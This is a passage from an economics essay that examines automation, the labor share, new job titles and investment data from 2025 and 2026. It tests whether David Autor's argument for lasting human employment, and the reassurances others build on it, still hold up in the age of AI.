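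Total wages are value added times the labor share, and automation pushes these in opposite directions. It makes production cheaper, which raises value added and with it the demand for labor. This is the productivity effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, and the one Autor emphasized. Automation also lowers the labor share as machines take over tasks, which is the displacement effect. New tasks also raise productivity, but they raise the labor share too (the reinstatement effect), so they always increase the demand for labor.

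Improving a machine that already does a task displaces nobody, so workers mostly get the productivity effect. For example, replacing a bakery's mixer with a faster one benefits the bakers, though the first mixer may not have.

### Why mediocre machines can lower wages

If automation cuts the labor share from 60 to 50 percent, value added has to grow by 20 percent to keep total wages the same. That growth depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the person it replaces. The exact formula is in an earlier draft, *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018). It gives the approximate results below when people do 60 of 100 tasks, machines take over one more, and the elasticity is one. The amounts of labor and capital are fixed, so any change in total wages is a change in pay.

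| Cost of the machine, relative to the person | Rise in output | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.1 percent | −1.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.7 percent | −1.0 percent |
| 19 percent | 1.7 percent | None |
| 10 percent | 2.3 percent | +0.6 percent |

Under these assumptions, a machine that halves the cost of a task still lowers wages, and only one that cuts the cost by more than four-fifths raises them. Wages do better than this in real economies because profitable machines attract investment, and more capital makes workers more productive. But the order of the rows would stay the same, so a machine barely good enough to buy would still be a greater threat to wages than a much better one. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies like the one in the top row "so-so technologies". Their example is automated customer service, which replaced people without doing the job especially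 well.

The same machine is more valuable where wages are high, because it saves more money. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this may be why automation seems to have been better for labor demand in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where middle-aged production workers are scarce, than in the United States. Their research on the United States found lower demand for labor in the industries and local areas that used industrial robots most.

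The mechanization of American farming shows the effects working together. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread, labor's share of agricultural income fell from 33 to 17 percent. Demand for labor across the economy still grew. Production shifted toward industry, where workers received a larger share of income, and that share rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent in 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo interpret the rise within industry as a sign of new factory and clerical tasks.

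### The American economy since 1947

To measure these effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo split the growth of total American wages per person into parts, including growth in output per person and the movement of production between industries with high and low labor shares. They then removed the change in each industry's labor share that wages and the cost of capital could explain, using an elasticity of 0.8. They attributed the remaining change to the changing division of tasks between people and machines, counting a fall over five years as displacement and a rise as reinstatement.

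| Percent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total wages per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

For four decades after the war, displacement and reinstatement almost exactly canceled out. After 1987 displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed, which reduced demand for labor by about 10 percent over thirty years. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced it by about 30 percent. Total wages per person hardly grew after 2000.

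The table also shows that wage growth fell by 1.17 points a year, and that slower productivity growth accounts for 0.86 of those points, or nearly three-quarters. The worsening balance of tasks accounts for about 0.34, roughly two-thirds of it from faster displacement and one-third from slower reinstatement. Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that the two problems are connected, since new tasks raise productivity and so-so automation hardly does.

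They infer reinstatement from any rise in an industry's labor share that remains after accounting for wages and capital costs, rather than counting new tasks. If firms gained more power to set prices or hold down pay, the labor share would fall and the method would record displacement even if the machines had not changed. If an industry automated some tasks and added others within the same five years, the method would record only the net effect, so both displacement and reinstatement may be larger than the table shows.

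They checked the results against other data. Industries with more robots or more routine jobs showed a larger shift away from labor, and industries with more new job titles showed a shift toward it. This makes the general story credible for the period after 1987, though the correlations can't confirm the exact rates. They favor the explanation that the balance changed because firms had stronger incentives to automate, for example because American tax law subsidizes equipment and taxes employment, but they say they don't have a complete answer.

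### Counting new job titles

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) looked for new work directly. American census respondents describe their jobs in their own words, and clerks match each description to an index of about 35,000 job titles. When clerks repeatedly find a description that fits no existing title, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Following Lin, Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 to find added titles, then removed those that only reworded existing ones. For instance, they excluded "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already listed.

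The titles that survived include airplane designer (1950), mental-health counselor (1970), artificial intelligence specialist (2000) and sommelier (2010). A title enters the index when enough people use it, which can be long after the first person did the job. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, and restaurants employed sommeliers well before 2010. Most new titles describe more specialized versions of older work or small trades that grew, and few describe work nobody had done before.

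By this estimate, roughly 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work. People often repeat the figure as the share of workers in jobs that did not exist in 1940, but a list of titles cannot support that stronger claim.

The share of workers in new work is an estimate because the Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title. If an occupation has 200 titles and 10 of them are new, researchers assume that 5 percent of its workers are in new work, so a new title with a few hundred holders counts as much as an old one with a hundred thousand.

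Two years later, much the same team tested that method on confidential survey responses from 2011 to 2023, matching workers' own descriptions of their jobs to the titles in the index. They found that 18.3 percent of workers held a title added since 1970. The older method gives about one in three for the same titles, so it overstated new work by roughly four-fifths. If the error were equally large for titles added since 1940, the 60 percent estimate would fall to about 33 percent. The error is probably smaller, because workers have had more time to move into jobs with titles from the 1950s, and because the newer method is designed to favor classifying doubtful cases as old work. The true figure is likely between a third and 60 percent. That is still a lot of new work, but it is no longer safe to claim that most jobs are new since 1940.

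### Which inventions create new work

New titles might appear wherever employment is growing for other reasons. To measure technology's role, the 2024 study used software to compare the text of every American utility patent issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. The first was its list of job titles, which indicate what the occupation produces, and the second was the description of its workers' tasks in the government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. A patent that closely resembled the titles counted as augmentation, meaning an invention that improves or extends what the occupation offers, while one that resembled the tasks counted as automation.

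A 1999 patent on strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for personal appearance workers, a group that includes nail technicians. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat counted as automation for laundry workers. The same invention can do both. A patent on handling health-care paperwork electronically augmented computer scientists and automated the work of health record technicians.

Occupations with many augmentation patents tend to have many automation patents too. The correlation between the two was 0.74 from 1980 to 2018, so the results depend on occupations that had more of one kind than the other, such as industrial engineers, who had more augmentation patents, and machinists, who had more automation patents. In occupations with 10 percent more augmentation patents, new job titles appeared about 2 percent faster over a decade. Automation patents made no consistent difference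 once augmentation patents were taken into account.

Among occupations in the same industry, those with 10 percent more augmentation had 0.14 percent more employment growth over a decade, and those with 10 percent more automation had 0.10 percent less. Inventors may be drawn to occupations that are already growing, so Autor and colleagues also used breakthrough patents from twenty years earlier to predict later ones. Breakthroughs are patents that differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, and their timing was hard to foresee. With this method the effects were larger, at 0.36 percent more growth for augmentation and 0.42 percent less for automation.

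This is the best evidence that the two kinds of technology have different effects on workers. But it compares occupations within an industry, so it can't show whether augmentation created enough jobs in the whole economy to replace those that automation removed. The study's results are more discouraging after 1980, when the same increase in augmentation patents led to roughly half as many new job titles as before, and automation reduced demand for labor more strongly. The authors warn that their measures are too coarse for firm conclusions about this change, but it agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's decomposition, which uses entirely different data.

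Technology is only one source of new work. Occupations exposed to Chinese imports after 1990 gained new titles more slowly, although they had not lagged in the previous two decades. New titles appeared faster in occupations where changes in the population's age raised demand, especially in care and personal services such as practical nursing. New work therefore depends partly on demand, as employment in existing services does.

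### Who gets new work and what it pays

Before 1980 a large part of new work was in factories and offices, in the middle of the pay scale. Since then it has moved to the professions and, to a lesser extent, to low-paid services. For people without a college education, new jobs in personal and health services have largely replaced the new factory and clerical jobs of earlier decades. Polarization was therefore a change in where new jobs appeared as well as a loss of old ones.

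In the survey responses, new work goes disproportionately to people who are young, educated and living in cities. Within the same occupation, industry and county, workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely than high school graduates to be in new work; the average for all workers was 18.3 percent. Workers under 30 were the most likely of any age group, and those over 55 the least. A 58-year-old whose job disappears is therefore at a disadvantage in getting one of the jobs that replace it, even if there are enough of them.

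Workers in new job titles earned about 17 percent more than others between 2011 and 2023, mostly because new titles are concentrated in better-paid occupations. Among similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county, the gap was only about 1.8 percent, or roughly $1,100 on a salary of $60,000. This gap was 3.8 percent for new titles connected with technology, such as database administrator, and 1 percent for others, such as conference planner. The researchers had a language model classify which new work was connected with technology, then checked the results by hand. Only about a third of new work was.

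The premium was also larger for newer titles:

| When the title entered the index | Pay relative to titles that existed by 1970 |
|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 percent |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6 percent |
| 2000–2018 | +4.7 percent |

Autor and colleagues attribute this to a scarcity of people who can do a new job, which fades as others learn it. The data fit this account, but they come from a single period, so recent titles may have been better paid from the start. Able workers may also seek out new jobs, but people who had held new work in 1940 still earned more in 1950, even after accounting for whether they were in new work then, which suggests that they had learned something valuable.

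The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a summary by the authors' own research center, calls new work "a key force offsetting the effects of automation". The wage premium supports the idea that new work makes expertise scarce and valuable, but it is little help in estimating the size of the offset, which requires knowing how many jobs disappeared. The census index can't be used to count those jobs because the bureau seldom deletes titles that nobody uses any more.

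### From past titles to future tasks

New work has also arrived slowly. In 1950, 7.2 percent of workers held titles added in the previous twenty years. The later count of 18.3 percent covers about five decades. Both figures imply that new titles added a little under 4 percentage points of employment per decade, although such titles fill up gradually and the actual pace was surely less even. When a city switched to dial telephones, local operator jobs fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade. The economy could absorb that loss in one occupation, but if many occupations shrank that fast at once, new work would have to appear several times faster than it ever has in these records.

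Even the latest count is less current than it seems, because the bureau last updated the index in 2018. The survey responses from 2019 to 2023 therefore contain no titles first recognized in those years, including any for occupations created by generative AI.

The larger uncertainty is whether people or machines will do the new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have the advantage in them. They mention in a footnote that some new tasks, such as automated detection, suit machines from the beginning, but their model leaves those out. The assumption is harmless in a study of past job titles, which record tasks that people were hired to do. A new task that went straight to a machine would never have produced a job title, so it would not appear in the census index. The 60 percent figure, or a lower one, is therefore good evidence that new kinds of work for people kept appearing between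 1940 and 2018. It can't show that people will get the next new tasks if machines can learn them as quickly as people can.

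## Tasks that machines could not do, and how that limit has moved

The sixth step of Autor's argument is that some tasks stay out of machines' reach. He based this on the fact that, for most of their history, computers did not learn tasks, so a programmer had to spell out every step.

A payroll program follows nearly the same procedure that clerks once followed by hand. Autor cites economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them manually, with most of the decline after 1980. Firms therefore had a strong reason to computerize any task with known steps, but cheaper computing helped little with tasks whose steps were not known.

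### What people know but cannot explain

Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." His example, which Autor quotes in the 2014 paper, was driving, which nobody can learn by studying the theory of the car. Autor's own examples were breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, recognizing a species of bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and forming a hypothesis about something poorly understood. People do these things with tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully describe.

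Moravec's paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Autor argues that formal problems are easier to program because people invented arithmetic and logic to solve them, so the rules are already written down. Movement, common sense and spoken language are abilities that humans evolved, so programmers have to reverse-engineer them.

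Polanyi's paradox is about whether people can state the rules for a task, while Moravec's is about which abilities are hard to give a machine. The two overlap, but some tasks fall under only one. Writing a persuasive paragraph falls under Polanyi's because nobody can state complete rules for it, but not under Moravec's, because writing is a fairly recent invention that no one-year-old can do. If the lack of stated rules is the only obstacle, a machine that doesn't need them should be able to write well, though it might still be unable to clear a table. This is roughly what has happened since 2015.

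### Simplifying the surroundings

Autor expected engineers to get around Polanyi's paradox in two ways. One was environmental control, which means simplifying the surroundings until an inflexible machine can work in them. Car factories use robots to install windshields on an assembly line, but a technician replaces a broken windshield, because removing the old glass, preparing the frame and fitting the new pane require constant adjustment.

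Cars depend on environmental control because they need smooth, hard surfaces, which rarely occur in nature. Roads, parking lots and other sealed surfaces cover about 43,000 square miles of the lower 48 states, roughly the area of Ohio.

Autor's most detailed case is Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012. In a traditional warehouse, workers called pickers run and climb among the shelves to find goods. In a Kiva warehouse, the work goes like this:

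1. A robot drives under a rack of shelves, lifts it and carries it to the packing area.
2. A laser pointer, controlled by software, shows the picker which item to take.
3. The picker packs the item, labels the box and drops it into a chute.
4. The robot takes the rack away until somebody needs it again.

The warehouse robots only move shelves across a level floor, and people do all the handling. Pickers who no longer walk can fill more orders, so they are more productive at the task that remains, as Autor's argument predicts. But software has also taken over finding the goods, and most adults can quickly learn the work that is left. By the reasoning in Autor and Thompson's later work on expertise, this would tend to hold down pickers' wages.

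Google's self-driving car also relied on environmental control, though less obviously. Autor compared it to a train "running on invisible tracks." Engineers mapped the roads, signals and signs in detail, and the car compared its sensor data with the map. It could brake or turn by itself to avoid pedestrians and other cars, but a person had to take over if it met an unexpected detour, or a crossing guard where the map showed a traffic light.

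### Learning from examples

The other way around the paradox was machine learning, in which a program infers how to do a task from examples. Autor illustrates it with recognizing a chair. An engineer might write a rule that a chair has legs, arms, a seat and a back, but this rule misses the many chairs that lack arms or a back. If the engineer drops those requirements, small tables count as chairs. A child can easily tell a chair from a table but can't explain how.

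A machine-learning program starts instead with a large collection of pictures that people have labeled. It estimates which features make an object more or less likely to be a chair, then applies those estimates to new pictures. This moves the limit on automation, because the engineer no longer needs a set of rules, such as a definition of a chair, but does need enough examples and some way to tell a good result from a bad one.

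In 2015 Autor was not very impressed with tools such as Google Translate, voice commands and Netflix recommendations, whose results he judged "uncannily accurate at times; typically only so-so; and occasionally unfathomable." IBM's Watson had beaten champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but in the same match it answered "Toronto" in a category on US cities. Google had used 16,000 processors to find cats in YouTube videos, and Autor pointed out in his 2014 paper that one of the "cats" looked more like a pair of coffee cups.

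Autor regarded machine-learning systems as prototypes. He reported that some researchers expected more data and computing power to bring them up to human level or beyond, while others thought they would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. Autor was particularly interested in whether the systems could reason about what an object is for. A traffic cone looks somewhat like a chair, but a person who thinks about human anatomy can tell that it would be an uncomfortable seat. He suspected that a program might not learn this from pictures, however many it had.

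### The 2015 examples in late 2026

The limit has moved the most in language and analysis. A chatbot can now write a persuasive paragraph, summarize a legal document or suggest hypotheses to explain a puzzling result. People already use chatbots for such work, as the records of Claude conversations in Demirer and colleagues' study illustrate. Engineers found ways to train machines on the enormous number of examples people had left behind, without anyone discovering the rules of good writing.

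"Typically only so-so" is therefore out of date for the best language systems. "Occasionally unfathomable" is still fair, since a system can insert an invented fact into an otherwise excellent paragraph. Autor noted in 2015 that programmers can't find out from a machine-learning program why it does what it does. This makes such programs hard to check, because a reviewer has no rules to inspect and must judge the output. Suggesting a hypothesis is also only part of research, and testing one may take months in a laboratory.

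Phone apps can identify a bird from a photograph. Many chatbots also accept pictures and can explain why a traffic cone would make a bad seat. The chatbots probably learned to do this largely from text about how people use things, so Autor may still have been right about the limits of programs that learn from pictures alone.

Google's self-driving car project became Waymo, which sells rides in several American cities in cars with nobody at the wheel. This is a large advance on the earlier car, which needed a person to take over at a detour. But Waymo still maps an area in detail before it operates there, and remote staff can advise a car when its software can't resolve a situation. The cars combine machine learning with the environmental control that Autor described, and they don't yet drive everywhere a person can.

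Autor wrote that no cost-effective robot could replace a human warehouse picker. Amazon has since introduced robotic arms that pick individual items, including one with touch sensors that it announced in 2025. People still handle goods the arms can't manage, so Autor's claim still holds for the job as a whole, though not for every item.

Of the examples in "Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?", repair in unprepared settings has held up best. Technicians still replace broken windshields, and no company appears to offer a robot that can do the whole job in a customer's driveway. The damage varies from car to car, and a mistake can crack the new glass.

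Some of Autor's smaller examples were less reliable. Food factories were already breaking eggs by machine in 2015, with each egg held in place, so that task required tacit knowledge only in an ordinary kitchen. He also suggested that within a few years many shops might use radio tags to scan purchases without a cashier. Some clothing chains do, but supermarkets mostly still use barcodes and often have customers scan their own shopping.

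The limit on what machines can do has moved furthest in tasks where examples are plentiful and mistakes are easy to correct, and least in physical work where the surroundings keep changing. This partly reverses the pattern Autor described, in which computers helped professionals and had little effect on the work of cleaners and repairers.

Near the end of the 2014 paper, Autor considered what would happen if breakthroughs brought rapid progress in automating both abstract and manual tasks. He pointed to the history of farming, factories, cars and construction, where new jobs eventually more than replaced the old ones. This is a weak answer, because people kept their advantage in judgment and flexibility in all those cases, and the hypothetical breakthroughs would remove it. He was also "fairly confident" that technology would keep raising demand for skilled labor. That is less certain now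 that machines can do much of the writing and analysis that skilled workers are paid for.

### High-skill jobs after 2000

If computers make professionals more valuable, professional jobs should grow as computers improve. In Autor's own data, this growth slowed sharply around 2000, a possible early warning for his argument. When he ranked occupations by their average pay in 1979, the top fifth gained no share of employment between 1999 and 2007 and recovered only modestly by 2012.

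The loss of employment share was also reaching better-paid occupations. The highest-ranked occupation to lose share was at about the 45th percentile in the 1980s, about the 55th in the 1990s and above the 75th after 1999. Autor reports that, among college-educated workers, the share in professional, technical and managerial jobs fell by more than a percentage point between 1999 and 2012, while the share in manual service jobs rose by 1.5 points.

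One explanation is that machines had begun to replace professionals. Autor did not rule this out, but he doubted it because he would have expected firms to be investing heavily in hardware and software if it were true. Instead, private investment in information processing equipment and software fell from almost 5 percent of GDP in 2000 to 3.5 percent in early 2014, a level last seen in 1995.

Other economists read the same facts differently:

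- Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued that firms need many problem-solvers while they install a new technology and fewer once it is running.
- Robert Gordon argued that the computer revolution had petered out.

Autor objected that under either explanation investment would have leveled off, but it fell by a full percentage point of GDP between 2000 and 2002. He thought the drop looked like a bursting bubble, which might have reduced innovation and the demand for skilled workers. He also blamed recessions and competition from China for some of the wider weakness in the labor market.

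Autor's investment test was weak even in 2014. It measured spending, but computing had become far cheaper, so 3.5 percent of GDP bought much more of it in 2014 than in 1995. Firms could have replaced some professionals without spending a larger share of national income on computing. Still, Autor was probably right that computers were not yet replacing professionals on a large scale. If they had been, the later shift toward highly paid occupations that Deming, Ong and Summers found would be surprising.

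### The investment test today

The result of the test has now changed. The series that Autor used, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software*, rose from an annual rate of $1,311 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $1,562 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or from about 4.4 percent of U.S. GDP to about 4.9 percent. An investor commentary, Zacks' *welcome to the current us macro set up*, reported that by May 2026 the ratio had passed its 2000 peak for the first time.

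It has probably risen further since then. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent, according to the first official estimate, reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter on strong* (2026). The whole economy grew at 4.3 percent, according to the later estimate in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

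Computers account for most of the increase. The table combines the total with the bureau's separate *Private fixed investment* series for computers and for other equipment. The software figures are the total minus both series, so they are approximate.

| Billions of dollars, annual rate | First quarter 2025 | Fourth quarter 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and related equipment | 223 | 326 | +103 |
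| Other information processing equipment | 362 | 359 | −3 |
| Software | 726 | 781 | +55 |
| Total | 1,311 | 1,466 | +155 |

In the first quarter of 2026, computer investment was 73.3 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. If it had stayed at its early-2025 level, total investment would have remained at about 4.4 percent of GDP. Almost all of the rise in that share over the year therefore came from computers, many of them for AI data centers.

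Firms are now making the kind of investment Autor said he would expect if machines were moving up the skill ladder, which removes his main reason for doubting that they are. This spending on AI capacity also shows that companies expect people to use a great deal of AI.

Today's surge in investment doesn't show that machines are replacing professionals. Autor argued that replacement would cause heavy investment, but heavy investment can have other causes. In the late 1990s, investment in information technology rose by about 0.2 percent of GDP a year while professional and managerial jobs grew quickly. Firms were apparently buying computers that made those workers more useful. The same could be true of some of today's spending.

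Data centers also make the figures harder to interpret, because the company that buys the computers is often not the one that uses them for its own work. A law firm that uses AI instead of hiring junior lawyers will typically pay a subscription, which counts as a running cost, while the investment appears in the accounts of the data center's owner. The owner may have bought the machines to train new models, to serve students and hobbyists, or to prepare for demand that hasn't arrived. Autor's series doesn't separate spending for these purposes from spending on machines that replace lawyers.

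The series leaves out the data-center buildings too. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* adds them to spending on computers and software, for a total of over $1 trillion a year, or about 3.5 percent of GDP. This share matches Autor's figure for 2014 only by coincidence, since his series also includes other equipment. Apricitas thinks its total is probably too low, because computer parts and some software development are hard to count in official statistics.

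A high ratio also doesn't mean that all the spending creates work in the United States. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that imports of computer chips and other AI-related goods surged in the third quarter of 2026. A chip made abroad counts as American investment when an American company installs it, but the jobs making it are elsewhere.

Finally, Autor attributed the last peak in this ratio to a bubble, and the current one could be another. If data-center companies have overestimated demand, investment will fall again as it did after 2000. That fall would be poor evidence that professionals' jobs were safe, because the computers already installed would remain available, probably at lower prices.

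## How the argument is used to answer fears about AI

The investment figures can't settle whether AI is replacing professionals. Politicians, banks and commentators who want to calm fears about it mostly rely on history instead, and often on Autor's own examples. Their reasoning usually has this form:

1. Earlier automation left people enough tasks, or created enough new ones, to keep most of them employed.
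2. AI resembles earlier automation in the respect that made this possible.
3. So most people will stay employed.

The historical record mostly supports the first premise. The second is harder to establish, because AI resembles earlier machines only in some ways. Autor's argument depends on people still being able to do some valuable tasks better or more cheaply than machines.

The conclusion that AI won't cause mass unemployment in the next few years requires the second premise to hold only for the AI that firms will use in that time. The stronger conclusion, that AI will never cause it, requires the premise to hold for every AI system that anyone will ever build.

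### Bank tellers in politics, new jobs on Wall Street

In March 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a gathering of technology companies that there was too much fear of AI simply replacing jobs. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025), he said the cash machine had made bank tellers more productive, and that more people now work in "customer service in the financial sector" than when the machine was introduced, at higher pay. That category is broad enough to grow even if teller jobs disappear. On another occasion, according to a transcript published by the fact-checking organization Gigafact, he said there were more people working as bank tellers. This is true only if the count starts around 1970, before banks had many machines.

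Vance relies on Autor's second step, in which the remaining tasks become more valuable, and on the record of American invention. He asked who would claim that the transistor, the metal lathe or the steam engine had made people less productive. Few would, but the dispute about AI is over whether firms will still need the workers. He also said higher wages at McDonald's mean more kiosks. He welcomed companies that innovate because they lack cheap labor, but didn't discuss where the cashiers would go.

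Bank of America's economists relied more on the creation of new kinds of work. In a note of April 28, 2026, they wrote that the "Armageddon narrative" about AI fits badly with theory and evidence, as Lichtenberg reported in *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic* (2026). Their main statistic was that 60 percent of today's American jobs did not exist in 1940, a stronger claim than the census job titles can support. They also repeated the bank teller story and added that word processors had moved clerical workers into coordination and spreadsheets had expanded accounting departments.

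The bank did give a reason to think AI is similar. It cited an estimate by the International Labour Organization, the UN's labor agency, that AI would mainly help workers in 13 percent of the world's jobs and could automate only 2.3 percent. But the note also calls agentic AI, which carries out long sequences of steps on its own, a "more structurally disruptive force" and "AI as worker itself." If that description is right, a classification that treats AI as an assistant may soon be out of date.

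Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, relies on the fourth step, demand. He expects a "Jevons employment effect," in which cheaper legal, accounting and consulting work expands the market so much that firms hire more people. This requires an elasticity of demand well above one, since labor is only part of what clients pay for. Lichtenberg reasonably doubts the effect will occur, because clients may already have been getting most of the memos and financial models they wanted.

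### Tasks, jobs and the "ATM phase"

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues in *What Bank Tellers and Radiologists Can Tell Us about Our Job Security* (2026) that alarming forecasts confuse automating tasks with eliminating jobs. CCIA is a technology trade group with an obvious interest in reassuring people about AI. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Since then, the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown from about 260 to over 400. Hinton has admitted that he spoke too broadly and got the timing wrong.

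Autor's whole argument depends on the distinction between tasks and jobs, which is sound. But a job survives the automation of some of its tasks only while people still do the others and customers still want them. In Wagener's account of banking, the second condition fails. He writes that mobile banking reduced the demand for relationship bankers, yet he concludes that the tellers "didn't disappear, they turned into relationship bankers." He concedes that tools that help workers now may replace them later.

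Schickling, Vanguard's chief economist, thinks AI is closer to the "ATM phase" of the bank teller story, in which a machine takes over some tasks, than to the mobile-banking phase, in which customers stopped needing the branch. The share of bank customers who mainly used branches fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. He points out that this change required not only phones but also a law, passed in 2000, that gave electronic signatures the same standing as ink. He expects AI to cause large job losses only when firms combine it with new business models and new ways of organizing work.

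This is a better argument than Vance's because it identifies what would have to change. But it also implies that a second phase may come, and gives no reason to think the first will last long. Schickling says that a mid-career teller in the 1980s had little to fear from the cash machine. But someone who became a teller in 2005 had a good deal to fear from what followed. AI is also spreading quickly, whereas AT&T took almost sixty years to replace its operators. In a January 2026 interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Jobs* (2026), Autor said that at least half of workers already use AI in their jobs, some without their employer's knowledge.

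Schickling answers the longer-run worry by arguing that mobile banking also created jobs, including for cybersecurity analysts and payment-platform engineers. The argument then depends on the creation of new work rather than on the teller example.

### Noah Smith's bet

The economics blogger Noah Smith published the most developed version of the case on Labor Day 2026, in his newsletter Noahpinion. He argues that AI has not reduced employment so far and tries to explain why. Software engineers now write less code but spend more time deciding what the AI should write, checking the result and fitting it into products. Smith thinks people generally don't know how they produce value at work, so a list of their tasks misses much of what would remain after automation. In his view, travel agents survived the internet because their work was a messy mixture of tasks, while elevator operators had little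 to do besides run the elevator.

He also adds to Autor's fourth step that more productive firms can offer more variety as well as lower prices, as General Motors did when it overtook Ford with more models and colors. Buyers who would not want a second identical car may want a different one. Variety could delay the saturation of demand that Bessen found in textiles and steel, though it did not prevent saturation in cars.

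Smith's own argument about the long run is that AI would have to act much more independently to replace people wholesale, and that this independence would make it less reliable from a human point of view. He therefore predicts that people will always have jobs keeping AI agents on track, though he calls this a bet and says no one knows whether the present situation can last indefinitely.

The bet has two weaknesses. Supervision employs many people only if each supervisor can oversee just a few agents, or if the amount of work grows enormously. Other AI systems must also be unable to do the supervising. One of Smith's readers argues that they are, because having agents review agents costs too much at current error rates and may never correct mistakes well enough. The reader limits this argument to current designs, so it better supports the claim that AI won't take over supervision soon than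 the claim that it never will.

| | What they argue for | What they take for granted | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance | Past inventions raised productivity and pay | AI will do the same | No limit given |
| Bank of America | New jobs replaced old ones, and AI helps more workers than it replaces | AI agents will not reverse that balance | Concedes it cannot fully say |
| CCIA | Automating tasks differs from eliminating jobs | People will keep enough of the tasks | So far, plus a projection to 2030 |
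| Schickling | Large losses require firms to reorganize work | Reorganization is not close | Until firms reorganize |
| Smith | AI creates tasks, and agents need supervisors | AI cannot do the supervising | "Always," as a bet |

People can easily slide from the weaker conclusion to the stronger. The full title of *The End of Work*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, goes from "not yet" to "maybe not ever." The commentary cites Autor for the idea that AI can spread expertise to nurses and paralegals, and describes the result as an expansion of the labor market's middle. Autor's claim was more conditional, and his views on AI have changed considerably since 2015.

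### Autor on AI from 2022 to 2026

Six months before ChatGPT appeared, Autor (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, kept the idea from his earlier framework that jobs consist of tasks that people or machines can do, but gave up the idea that computers can do only tasks with known rules, because machine learning had removed that limit. He found it harder to say what AI could not do than what it could. He was also not persuaded that AI's ignorance of context would keep it out of high-stakes decisions, since people make such decisions unreliably themselves.

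He still did not expect labor income to disappear. One reason was that technology, rising wealth and changing tastes had always created new demands for human skills. The other was his belief that artificial general intelligence was decades away, if it came at all. Until then, he expected people to keep their advantage in creativity, judgment, forming hypotheses and the common sense that children have. The second reason depended on a forecast about AI, and machines have since made a lot of progress in several of these abilities.

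Still, Autor was not especially optimistic about workers in the review. He expected the labor share to fall further, but argued that employment need not fall with it, because people who need an income will work for lower wages. He noted that employment rates are generally higher in poor countries than in rich ones. So most people could stay employed while workers do badly. The review's subtitle ends in "vast uncertainty," and he wrote that the range of technological possibilities had widened.

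Two years later, Autor sounded more confident. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) called the fear of joblessness misplaced and predicted that rich countries "will run out of workers before we run out of jobs." He called this a demographic fact, since everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 is already alive. But birth rates determine only the number of workers, and the number of jobs in 2053 depends on what machines can do by then.

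The essay's main proposal is that AI could let people with some training do work now reserved for elite experts. Autor's example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. Nurses and doctors created the occupation in the 1960s by setting up training and certification and fighting the American Medical Association over the rules, and computerized records later made the work easier. Autor also cited an experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 percent. The weakest writers who used it did about as well as the median writer who didn't.

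The argument works only if AI can guide a trained worker, such as a nurse making a difficult diagnosis, but can't do the work alone or guide someone with no training. Autor bases this expectation on an analogy with YouTube videos about home wiring, which help an electrician but endanger an amateur because an old fuse box never quite matches the one in the video. The analogy is convincing for manual work in unfamiliar places, but less convincing for drafting a contract, where AI may also be able to handle an unexpected clause.

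In the working-paper version, *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), Autor describes his thesis as "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible." The AEI commentary omits this caution, which applies to rebuilding the middle class. Autor did forecast that we would have jobs. He also gave a caveat similar to his 2015 one, that no economic law makes new work offset automation, and added that automation had recently outpaced new work.

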